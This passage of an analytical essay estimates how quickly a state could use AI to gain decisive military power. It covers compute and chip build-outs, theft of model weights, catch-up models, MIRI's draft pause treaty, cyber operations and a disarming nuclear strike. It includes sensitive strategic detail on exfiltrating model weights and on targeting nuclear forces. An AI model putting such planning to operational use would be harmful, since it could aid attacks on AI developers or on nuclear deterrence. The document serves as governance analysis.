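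Another is conventional superiority, meaning the ability to win a specified war without nuclear weapons. This takes more than software. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Conventional superiority also has limits. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out that the United States is far stronger than Russia economically and conventionally, but Russia's nuclear forces limit how much the United States can coerce it.

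The most demanding end point is removing a rival's secure second strike. According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), an attacker would have to keep the defender from launching when it detects the attack, find and destroy the defender's missile submarines and mobile launchers, hit its silos, and intercept whatever survives. The attacker would have to do nearly all of this at once, and its leaders would have to be willing to start a nuclear war. Good missile defence would leave some room for error elsewhere but would also require a very large building programme.

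Only removing a nuclear-armed rival's second-strike capability would clearly give a state decisive military power over that rival. The other two end points could still decide a limited war, or a war with a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. A state could be close to one end point and far from another, so a single figure for its "AI breakout time" would mean very little.

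### Five hard cases

A state whose companies already have the world's best models has completed the second stage in advance only if one of those models can do the military work. Even then, the government may not control that model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses that year's dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon to argue that a supplier's rules can limit what a government does with commercial models. Mobilisation therefore includes getting legal and practical control of the model's weights and of the staff who understand them. A state with slightly worse models might start faster if it can use them on the first day.

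If a state rents compute abroad, the time its project would take depends on whether the owner lets it continue. Suppose the project needs 600 units of computing work, and the state can do 20 units a month at home and 80 in foreign data centres. It would need six months with both, and 30 with only its own machines. An analyst should publish both figures and say how likely the owner is to notice the project. Some treaty proposals would use this dependence deliberately. MIRI's draft mentions moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate it if a party left the treaty. Under Plan A, the United States might put new data centres in Mongolia, and China might put some in Canada. Each side could then destroy the other's machines there without attacking the other's territory.

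A country with a leading model and few factories shows that the starting stock has to include more than compute, models and people. Suppose it needs 20 months to mobilise compute, reach the capability and develop a new weapon. It also needs 36 months to build the factories, and then 12 months to produce the weapons and train the forces. If it starts the factories on the first day, the earlier rule for nuclear weapons applies:

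AI breakout time = the longer of (development time, factory construction time) + production and fielding time

That gives 36 + 12 = 48 months. A better model that halved the development time would not change this total unless it also helped build the factories faster. A cyber end point doesn't require the factories, so the same country might need little more than the 20 months. An estimate of the time to conventional superiority therefore has to count the factories and weapons a country starts with, as well as its compute.

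Theft can remove most of the second stage at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* predicts that rivals will steal American models if present trends continue, because companies will develop advanced AI before their security is good enough to keep states out. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model at scale and people able to adapt it. For the country with few factories, a stolen model that cut development from 20 months to 10 would save no time in getting a fleet of drones, but it would bring the cyber end point 10 months closer.

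If a state stole a model before deciding to break out, that model belongs in its starting stock, even if no outsider knows about it. If the state plans to steal one afterwards, an analyst should give separate estimates for success and failure. In either case, an estimate based only on models the state developed itself would be badly wrong, much as an estimate based on declared centrifuges would have been for Iraq before 1991.

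The last difficulty is that a state may never make an identifiable decision. Its companies could build data centres for commercial reasons while its scientists use the models for research and its armed forces buy whatever becomes useful. Pruet and colleagues note that different AI capabilities have tended to improve together, so a company trying to build a better programmer may also produce a much better hacker. The state could come close to an end point before its leaders had discussed one.

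The definition can still work if analysts treat the decision as hypothetical, as they did with Iran. They would ask at regular intervals how long the state would need if it decided today. Suppose the answer is 48 months, and a year later it is 42. The state has done six months' worth of the work in twelve, so it is moving at half the speed of an all-out effort. If the second answer is 36 months, it is already moving as fast as it would after a decision, whatever its leaders intend. Cheaper chips, a newly published model or the correction of an analyst's earlier mistake could also shorten the estimate without the state doing anything. To isolate the effect of the state's own efforts, analysts would have to recalculate the first estimate with the new prices, public models and evidence.

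## How long a state would need to reach the required AI capability

A government with enough working chips still needs a model that can do the military work. An analyst could estimate how long developing one would take much as Heinonen estimated enrichment time, by dividing the total work required by the work the state's machines can do in a month. Physics roughly determines how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computing it would take to produce a model able to design a submarine-tracking sensor, and that amount falls every year as training methods improve. A state might also skip the training by copying a finished model.

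### Chips as centrifuges

Developers count training work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. FLOP play roughly the part of separative work, and chips the part of centrifuges:

training time = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × FLOP each chip performs per second)

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's.

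The table assumes that each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 40% of the H100's peak at 16-bit precision. The smaller training run uses 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The larger uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a speculative estimate by the research nonprofit Epoch AI of the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
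|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 81,000 | 9 hours | 6 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2 weeks |

The third row matches a real site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 by early 2028. The world's largest AI data centre was about that size in August 2024. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's capacity has since doubled every seven months, and it would exceed a million H100-equivalents by late 2026 if that trend continued.

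These are minimum times for one faultless training run on well-connected chips. Developers usually run many smaller experiments first, and some large runs produce disappointing results. Even so, a state that already has a large data centre could repeat a 2025 training run in weeks or months. A state without one may need longer to build it than to train the model.

### Building data centres and getting chips

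Epoch AI tracks large American data center projects through satellite images and permits. It records when construction starts, when a site first draws power and when it reaches one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear plant. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Quartz (2026) reports that the fastest gigawatt site, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, was planned to take 12 months.

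Smaller sites can be built faster, which explains why the record is about four months while a gigawatt site takes 12. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* uses that record to recommend that a state leaving an AI treaty give four months' notice, so that the other members can respond if a state outside the treaty starts building. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice.

A state could also do most of the building in advance. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre normally starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, once the building has been fitted out and the chips installed and connected. A government with finished, empty halls and chips in storage might therefore need about five months. It would need less time if it took over a commercial data centre that was already running.

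Getting the chips can take much longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the delay at almost nothing for a developer that rents chips, about half a year for one that buys up to $1 billion worth, and one to three years for one that needs a new data centre. A new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five years.

China faces this last problem because the United States restricts chip exports. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. In 2026 Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and got nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which gave it roughly 200 times as much computing in total. The forecast for 2028 is 11 times as much memory and nine times as much computing per gigabyte, or about 100 times as much computing in total.

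A change in trade policy could shorten China's path much faster than a new chip factory could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Analysts would have to revise their estimate of how long China needs as soon as the chips arrived, much as they would revise Iran's breakout time if it received a shipment of finished centrifuges.

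### Better methods

The computation required also falls over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, cites an estimate that the FLOP needed to train a model of a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a training run takes Horinger six months today, a year from now it would be able to train an equally capable model in two months on the same chips. A lagging state can get some of this gain by reading published research.

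The gain is uneven. According to the same source, the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut the work required by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress. An analyst who had assumed a steady factor of three a year would have missed it, and a state that made such an advance would have strong reasons to hide it.

Small differences in how fast training efficiency improves each year make a large difference to a long forecast. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the dangerous model would take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods. The cap would no longer prevent a state from training that model once methods became 500 times as efficient. That would take about nine years if efficiency doubled annually, under six if it tripled and under four if it rose fivefold.

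### The gap between China and the United States

From 2023 through December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates of the lag based on a single model are much less precise than the average suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on the index. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored slightly more in April, which implies a lag of seven and a half months. But the margin of error on DeepSeek's score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. A score of 141.0 would match OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025 and imply a lag of ten months, while 147.2 would roughly match Grok 4 from July and imply a lag of less than five months.

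Estimates of China's lag also depend on how analysts measure it. New models come out every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 explains that an analyst can measure the lag from the American model with the next higher or next lower score, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores. scaling01 prefers the curves because the other two methods overstate or understate the lag.

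By contrast, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. Part of the disagreement may come from the units, because a small difference in score can still represent several months of work if progress is slow or the test barely separates strong models. A breakout estimate has to be in months, so Epoch AI's measure is more useful here, though it is older.

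Both comparisons cover released models. A developer may have private models that are months ahead of its released ones, so the true gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller than the public one. Neither comparison includes the military skills a government would care about most.

### Copying a model

A state can also reach the required capability by copying a model that already has it. If the model's weights are public, the state only has to download them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. A country with no AI companies of its own can therefore start with roughly the capability that the best closed models had four months ago.

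A state could close the remaining gap overnight by stealing a trained model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a thief could copy in a little over two hours over a line carrying one gigabit a second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, copying would take about nine days, which might give its security staff time to notice. Either time is much shorter than a training run of several months.

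Storing and running a copy takes little equipment. The same model would fit in the memory of 13 H100 chips, which together cost less than half a million dollars in 2025. They could process only a few requests at once, so a state that wanted thousands of copies working on weapons research would still need a large data centre. But a few specialists could start testing and adapting the model within days.

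Stealing a model also gives a state only the capability the model had at the time of the theft. If the model can already do the military work, the state has reached the required capability. If not, the state has to improve it, and the time needed depends again on the speed of the state's own research. An analyst should therefore ask first whether any existing model meets the requirement, and then who could get it.

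### Gan's model of catching up

A country that trails the leader by seven months would not necessarily need seven months to catch up if the leader stopped. While the leader advances, the follower benefits from the leader's discoveries. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls this diffusion. As the follower gets closer, it has less to learn from the leader and must rely more on its own research.

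His formula for catch-up time is:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG ÷ a

T* is the number of months the follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. G is the capability gap when the leader stops, a is the capability the follower adds each month through its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. The ratio u compares the follower's monthly gain from diffusion with its monthly gain from its own research, both measured when the leader stops.

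The formula comes from a simple rule for how the gap shrinks. Own research removes a fixed amount each month, and diffusion removes a fixed share of what is left, so the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG. After t months, the remaining gap is:

gap after t months = (G + a ÷ δ) × e^(−δt) − a ÷ δ

T* is the time at which this reaches zero.

Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader, and this gap is set to 1. If the follower has been keeping pace, it advances by 1 every six months, so a + δ = 0.167 per month. If diffusion supplies 0.133 of this and the follower's own research 0.034, then u = 0.133 ÷ 0.034 = 3.9, and T* = ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months. The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. With no diffusion after the halt, it would need more than 29 months.

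The 12-month result comes from Gan's inputs. He took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which chose both by judgement, and calculated that diffusion would have to supply about 80% of the follower's initial progress to make them consistent. In his fuller model, where the follower's research also speeds up as its compute and models improve, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the initial progress, but nobody has measured either figure.

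The catch-up time implied by Epoch AI's lag depends heavily on diffusion. With no diffusion, the two are equal under the simple formula. If diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, catch-up takes twice as long as the lag.

| Lag behind a moving leader | Catch-up time with no diffusion | Catch-up time with 80% diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
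| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months |

MIRI's draft treaty estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, half of Gan's figure. The shorter estimate makes sense if Chinese developers depend mostly on their own research. Evidence on how much they learn from American models would narrow the estimate more than measuring the lag more precisely.

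Diffusion also affects which policies would lengthen catch-up time. In Gan's fuller model, halving the rate of diffusion, for instance by guarding algorithms more closely, raises catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, raises it from 12 months to 13.5. A complete theft of the leader's best model would reduce both G and T* to zero.

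### Why a pause shortens catch-up time

The Iran deal's breakout time was due to shrink as its limits expired, but Gan's catch-up time shrinks even if every limit stays in force and both sides obey. Gan assumes that a pause stops research into more capable models but that countries keep installing chips, doubling their compute every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but with each month of the pause, a country that is behind can close it more quickly if it decides to cheat.

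| Start of the secret advance | Follower in Gan's main case | Follower with as much compute as the leader |
|---|---|---|
| First day of the pause | 12 months | 4.4 months |
| After one year | 8.61 months | 2.37 months |
| After two years | 5.74 months | 1.22 months |

Both followers start six months behind the leader. The follower with equal compute needs less than six months because it has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress. In this case Gan also assumes no diffusion, so the follower does not slow down as it gets closer.

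A fixed deadline for inspectors would therefore become useless during a long pause. Suppose the treaty requires them to find a secret project within a year of its start. In the main case, that is just soon enough if the project starts on the first day of the pause. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

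Gan then asks how long two governments would keep paying for inspections. Shorter catch-up times require more monitoring, and each government will pay no more than the agreement is worth to it. With the costs and benefits he chose, the agreement stops being worthwhile when catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8 of the 36-month pause he assumes. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, the two could not reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost.

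Deterring a government from cheating takes less monitoring than reliably catching it. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection before the follower catches up is enough to make cheating unprofitable on the first day, although a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

All these numbers come from a scenario. Gan chose or borrowed the compute growth, the catch-up time and the value each government places on winning, and he describes them as illustrative. Epoch AI's finding that the record for a single site doubles every seven months makes his growth rate plausible, but it covers only the largest data centre at any time. A pause might also reduce demand for new chips, which would slow the shrinkage. Gan notes that overtaking a paused leader need not be decisive, because in his main case the leader restarts and still reaches the final milestone first.

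The general argument is stronger than the specific dates. If compute keeps growing and nothing else changes, a secret project would need less time each year. A treaty that froze models but not chips would therefore need faster detection every year to provide the same warning time.

### Where to set the limit for a pause

MIRI's draft treaty directly limits AI training and computing hardware. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* gives a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility.

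At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold but five years to reach the banned level. A violator who wanted to get there sooner would need a much larger cluster, which would be harder to hide. The limit on cluster size would be less effective against theft, because a stolen trillion-weight model would fit on 13 of the 16 permitted chips.

*Taking control* (2023) had already proposed the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for a worldwide moratorium. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of that size in November 2025, when MIRI published its draft, could produce a model that would have taken about ten times as much computing two years earlier. MIRI would therefore restrict research into better training methods and let a technical body update the thresholds. In an emergency, the head of that body could change key thresholds for up to 30 days before the United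 States and China had to approve.

The ceiling is also lower than the training compute of some models that anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft treaty would not withdraw these models, so a state could start a breakout from a better model than it would be allowed to train.

MIRI does not derive its ceilings from a breakout time, and it acknowledges that breakout time may be too short while the chips exist. A government that seized a monitored site with a million H100-equivalents could do a training run the size of Grok 4's in two weeks. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, MIRI estimates that rebuilding could take a decade or more. MIRI chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, and it relies on inspection and enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout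 time.

A proposal from September 2026 starts with a chosen breakout time instead, as American negotiators did with Iran. It would set the limit on permitted models so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build dangerous AI from them, meaning AI that can fully automate its own improvement or that could help someone carry out a biological attack. The goal is a true breakout time of at least one year, and the longer target allows for estimates that are two or three times too long.

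The limit would apply to models and chips together, so regulators could allow a better model if they also cut the number of chips that any one organisation could hold. If someone published a much more efficient training method, regulators would lower the limit and could order developers to delete models that were now above it. The proposal's author thinks AI could fully automate its own improvement within one or two years, so a limit set two to three years short of that point would already be below the current frontier. Developers would have to delete some of their best models, including GPT-6, as soon as the pause began.

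The argument for a low limit is that progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. In Gan's scenario, the leader, working at full speed, needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that distance takes 15 months and the second half takes three. By his equations, a limit set 60% of the way along would leave two months before the second milestone, and one set 80% of the way along would leave about three weeks. To leave a full year, regulators would have to set the limit only 10% of the way along, and to leave two years, they would have to set it before the first milestone.

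The author contrasts this with uranium, where each kilogram of weapons-grade material takes the same amount of work. That is correct, but the last stage of enrichment is also short, which is why the Iran deal capped enrichment far below weapons grade.

The main objection is that the figure of two to three years rests on judgement. Analysts of Iran's nuclear programme roughly agreed on how much work a bomb required, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how far a state is from dangerous AI. Given the same model, one government might estimate a breakout time of six months and another five years, and a state told to delete its best model would have a strong incentive to believe the longer estimate.

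Deletion is also hard to verify. Inspectors can weigh uranium that leaves a country, but they cannot prove that a developer has kept no copy of a model that fits on a single drive. Nobody can recall the copies of open models already released, so a state could start from the best of them whatever a treaty required. Engineers would also still know how they had built the deleted models, and could probably rebuild them faster than the first time.

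The Iran deal avoided part of this problem by limiting the number of centrifuges and the amount of uranium, which inspectors could check without agreeing on how long a bomb would take. An AI treaty could similarly limit FLOP and chips, and each government could use its own estimate of breakout time to decide which limits to accept. The limits would have to fall on a schedule. If efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and 10²³ after two to hold capability steady.

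## How long it would take to turn AI capability into decisive military power

A state with an AI model that can do the military work is roughly where Iran was in early 2025, when it was days away from enough material for a bomb but months away from a weapon. The time needed to turn such a model into decisive military power differs greatly depending on whether the state aims to disable a rival with cyber operations, win a conventional war or remove a rival's nuclear second-strike capability.

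### Disabling a rival with cyber operations

Much of the public evidence on AI hacking comes from simulations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with puzzles in which they must exploit a software flaw to reach a hidden piece of text. It also has them attack simulated company networks, where a model must complete many steps in sequence to get from the first break-in to full control. Testers repeat each attack and record how often the model succeeds and how far it gets. In 2026, new models solved harder puzzles and completed longer attacks than models from a year earlier, and they were improving quickly.

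A high success rate in such tests is weak evidence of whether an attack would be decisive. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts, a criminal who uses it against ten companies has a 97% chance of getting into at least one. A state that wants to disable ten separate systems at the same moment needs all ten attacks to work. With a 30% success rate per attack, its chance is about six in a million. With a 90% rate, its chance is 35%, and it would need a 99% rate to have a 90% chance overall. These figures assume the attacks are independent. A flaw shared by all ten systems would improve the state's odds, which is one reason governments use different software in their backup systems.

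Nuclear command networks are the hardest case. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani say the American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. An attacker can't test its software on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. The attacker has to build a replica, which will only be as accurate as its intelligence about the network. It also needs lasting access to the real systems, and the longer it stays inside, the more likely the defenders are to find it.

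Pimpale rates the attacker's chances higher. He expects old military software to contain many flaws and thinks AI is well suited to finding them. Many of these systems are not connected to the internet, but the Stuxnet worm reached isolated computers anyway. But he agrees that defenders who notice an intruder can fix the flaw the intruder used. In his shorter June 2026 article, he considers outright hacking of missile-warning systems unlikely and expects flaws found by AI to be more useful for confusing or delaying the defender.

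A model might find a usable flaw in hours, but getting into the right networks and staying there could take months or years. AI will also help defenders find and repair flaws, and nobody knows which side will gain more. If the cyberattack only gives missiles or an invasion more time to succeed, the state also has to wait until those forces are ready, so cyberattack is no longer the faster route to decisive power.

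### Winning a conventional war

To win a conventional war with new weapons, a state has to design and test them, produce them in quantity, train people to use them and work out how to fight with them. AI speeds up these steps very unevenly. Pimpale expects fast progress in signal processing and other software. He thinks satellites would take at least a year or two, and a new class of submarine five to seven years at best, even if AI did nearly all the design and engineering.

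He relies on a general rule called Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when only part of it speeds up:

new time = time AI cannot shorten + (time AI can shorten ÷ speed-up)

A hypothetical drone programme takes 48 months, half for design and software and half for physical testing, production and training. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the programme takes 24 + 2.4 = 26.4 months. Making the first half instantaneous would save only another 2.4 months.

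Recent drone programmes show how long the physical half of this work can take. In August 2023 the US Defense Department announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, largely by buying existing designs. By the deadline Replicator had reportedly delivered hundreds. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled deep into Russia on lorries. The drones were simple, but President Zelensky said the operation had taken more than a year and a half to prepare.

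But Replicator was a peacetime programme. A government that had ordered an AI breakout could take over civilian factories and accept more failures, so it would probably need less time than peacetime procurement has taken.

The case for much faster production starts with what weapons cost. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration, legal work and business development took another 21 to 22%. He regards most of the work in these categories as mental work that AI could do. The remaining 31 to 51% went on making their products, which combines manual labour, engineering and bought parts.

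Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. On these accounts, making research and administration free would cut costs by a factor of only two to three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%, which is possible if suppliers make the same savings. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is the cost of development and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales.

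Cheaper weapons don't necessarily arrive sooner, because someone still has to build the production line. Faster design doesn't shorten that work. If robots could build and run factories, production would take less time, and the strongest argument for a long estimate would be much weaker. Pimpale's forecast doesn't depend on better robots. He is unsure how far AI can help with mass production, because much of the necessary knowledge is held by factory workers and engineers who have never written it down.

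Danzig, the former navy secretary, thinks the main limit is whether armed forces can absorb the AI they are given. Many of the others Pruet and colleagues interviewed also called adoption the decisive factor. Pruet and colleagues compare this with the first electric factories, whose owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and took a long time to find better layouts.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will shape the use of AI in nuclear forces more than the technology itself. Militaries are often slow to adopt new capabilities. They may also trust a new system too much during early hype and too little later, when it works better than they believe. An AI breakout would take longer if a military trusted its systems too little, and a state that trusted them too much could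 believe it had completed the breakout when it had not.

Horowitz also expects states that are less confident in their own second strike to take more risks with AI. He is writing about nuclear forces, but the same may be true of conventional ones. If so, an insecure state would skip more tests and field new systems sooner than a secure one. An analyst who assumed that every military adopts AI at the same slow pace would underestimate how quickly insecure states adopt it.

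### Pimpale's estimate for a disarming strike

The most detailed published estimate, by Pimpale, is that removing a rival's second-strike capability would take two to five years. His scenario begins between 2032 and 2038, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. The leading models can do most programming and almost all routine office work, but they need not be superintelligent. He deliberately doesn't say how large a lead would be "sufficient".

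The easiest version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of the target's weapons are in known places: missiles in silos, bombers at airfields, mobile launchers in garages and many submarines in port. Only the few submarines at sea are hidden.

Russia, China and the United States can launch their silo missiles on warning, meaning before the attacker's warheads land. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and either Russia or China. A missile fired on a flattened path from a submarine close to the coast could hit inland targets in about ten minutes. In a 2006 article cited by Pimpale, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond. Pimpale estimates that destroying the capital would delay the response by about ten more minutes while authority to launch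 passed to someone else.

This step needs little help from AI, but it would be very hard to organise. Lieber and Press counted 799 targets in Russia and calculated that destroying them would take 2,890 warheads. The United States would need to get more than its usual eight or nine missile submarines to sea without alarming Russia. Pimpale thinks the preparation would take months, and that a single leak could put the target country on alert.

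Pimpale estimates that it would take a state with a large enough AI lead two to four years to build a system that can find an enemy's submarines. The system would need more than one kind of sensor. Radar satellites may be able to see a submarine's faint surface wake, especially if it is shallow or moving fast. Lasers can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres, but not through cloud, and neither method works through sea ice. AI would combine these signals with sonar and guide underwater drones to follow each submarine after it is detected.

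The drones matter because a submarine's known position quickly goes out of date. By Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a submarine within 2.25 miles. At an assumed speed of five knots, the submarine would leave that circle in less than half an hour.

Local sensors can't search a whole ocean. Pimpale mentions a magnetic detector, developed in China in 2017, with a range of about six kilometres. Each one could cover 113 square kilometres, so ten million square miles would require about 230,000 of them. The magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the detector's range would take eight times the sensitivity.

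Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which normally stay in garrison and become a problem for the attacker only if the defender has sent them out. Satellites that can follow trucks across an entire country are possible with today's technology, and the United States plans to launch its first in 2028.

The defender could respond within weeks or months by covering remote roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar, and opaque cloth, which blocks cameras. In Pimpale's scenario, the attacker then launches satellites that detect exhaust gas leaking through the covers, and the defender seals the covered roads or runs the trucks on electricity. By that stage the launchers would be confined to an expensive network of fixed shelters and would have lost much of the advantage of being mobile.

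**Missile defence.** Pimpale allows three to five years for a defence that could stop a weakened retaliation. The United States now has 44 interceptors for defending the whole country, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If misses are independent, the chance that a warhead gets past n interceptors is:

chance of getting through = 0.45ⁿ

A single surviving submarine might launch 100 warheads. The attacker would need to fire nine interceptors at each warhead, or 900 in total, to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. At today's price of about $70 million each, the interceptors would cost $63 billion. If AI cut the price to $3 million, as Pimpale thinks it could, they would cost $2.7 billion. The attacker could need far more than 900, because a decoy that diverts one interceptor may well divert the other eight.

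Pimpale would add about 100,000 small interceptors in orbit to hit missiles just after launch, at a total cost of roughly $20 billion. That is $200,000 each, about the current price of two star trackers. To finish in three to five years, the state would have to build and launch 55 to 91 interceptors a day, even if designing them and setting up the factories took no time.

The state can work on every part of the scheme at once, so the total time is that of the slowest part. Pimpale says missile defence is what makes the scheme viable. By his figures it takes three to five years, which is therefore the total. Two years would be enough only if the attacker could find nearly every weapon and did without missile defence. If the scenario begins between 2032 and 2038, the state would be ready between 2035 and 2043.

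The estimate also depends on the defender staying unprepared while the attacker builds. A surprise attack works best against a rival that keeps its launchers in garrison and most of its submarines in port. But nobody could hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and Pimpale acknowledges that missile defence fits an open build-up better than a secret one. A defender who saw the build-up would probably disperse its weapons, which would make every other task harder for the attacker.

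### Why deterrence might survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani examine the same submarines, launchers, missile defences and command systems, and conclude that deterrence will probably survive. They agree that AI could make each part of a disarming strike easier, but doubt that it could make all the parts reliable enough at the same time.

Finding all of a country's nuclear-armed submarines is difficult. If eight are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each, it has only a 66% chance of finding all eight. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can reduce the attacker's chances further by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

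Many of the defender's options are cheap and need no advanced AI, such as putting nets over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster. Decoy warheads cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That is 175 times what Pimpale expects his orbital layer to cost. The two systems differ, but the gap shows how much his estimate depends on AI making hardware cheap.

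Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear device smuggled in by land or carried into a port by an underwater drone. Destroying the enemy's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system can, by most accounts, pass launch authority to officers in a bunker.

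The attacker's leaders would also have to believe the plan would work, although nobody could have rehearsed it. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. The United States had a nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. It also did not attack during the parts of the Cold War when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines.

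The certainty a leader would want depends on how much damage the country would accept. If an enemy has 300 warheads, destroying 90% leaves 30 and destroying 98% leaves six. Many academics think that a strike with either number would be a catastrophe and that the difference hardly matters, but US policy has long treated limiting the damage as worthwhile. A government that would accept six explosions could consider itself ready years before one that would accept none.

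The two sides disagree most about whether the attacker can build faster than the defender can adapt. Both cite a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that this may be right when the attacker and defender have similar technology. But he thinks AI could give the attacker many years of extra progress, so that it overcomes each countermeasure before the defender has the next one ready. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think defenders can keep up without being at the frontier, because hiding is easier than finding everything.

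Pimpale's own figures support each side on different weapons.

| Attacker's project | Time needed | Defender's response | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites that follow mobile launchers | At least 1–2 years | Covered roads and decoys | Weeks to months |
| Finding submarines at sea | 2–4 years | A new class of submarine | At least 5–7 years |
| Missile defence | 3–5 years | More warheads | China added about 400 between 2020 and 2025 |

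The defender adapts faster on land. At sea it could fall behind if it had to replace its submarines, though it could change patrol routes and deploy decoys much sooner. With missile defence, the advantage depends on cost. In the earlier example, the attacker needs nine interceptors to stop each surviving warhead, so it has the advantage only if the defender pays more for a warhead and its missile than the attacker pays for nine interceptors.

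Today's lead would probably not be enough. If China were seven months behind and the project took three to five years, China would have models as good as those the project started with after seven months, and could spend the remaining 29 to 53 months using them to design decoys and repair its networks. The leader's models would have improved by then, but China would have the easier task. Pimpale's estimate therefore depends on a lead that lasts for years or keeps growing. He thinks this could happen if AI speeds up its own development and countries guard their research more closely.

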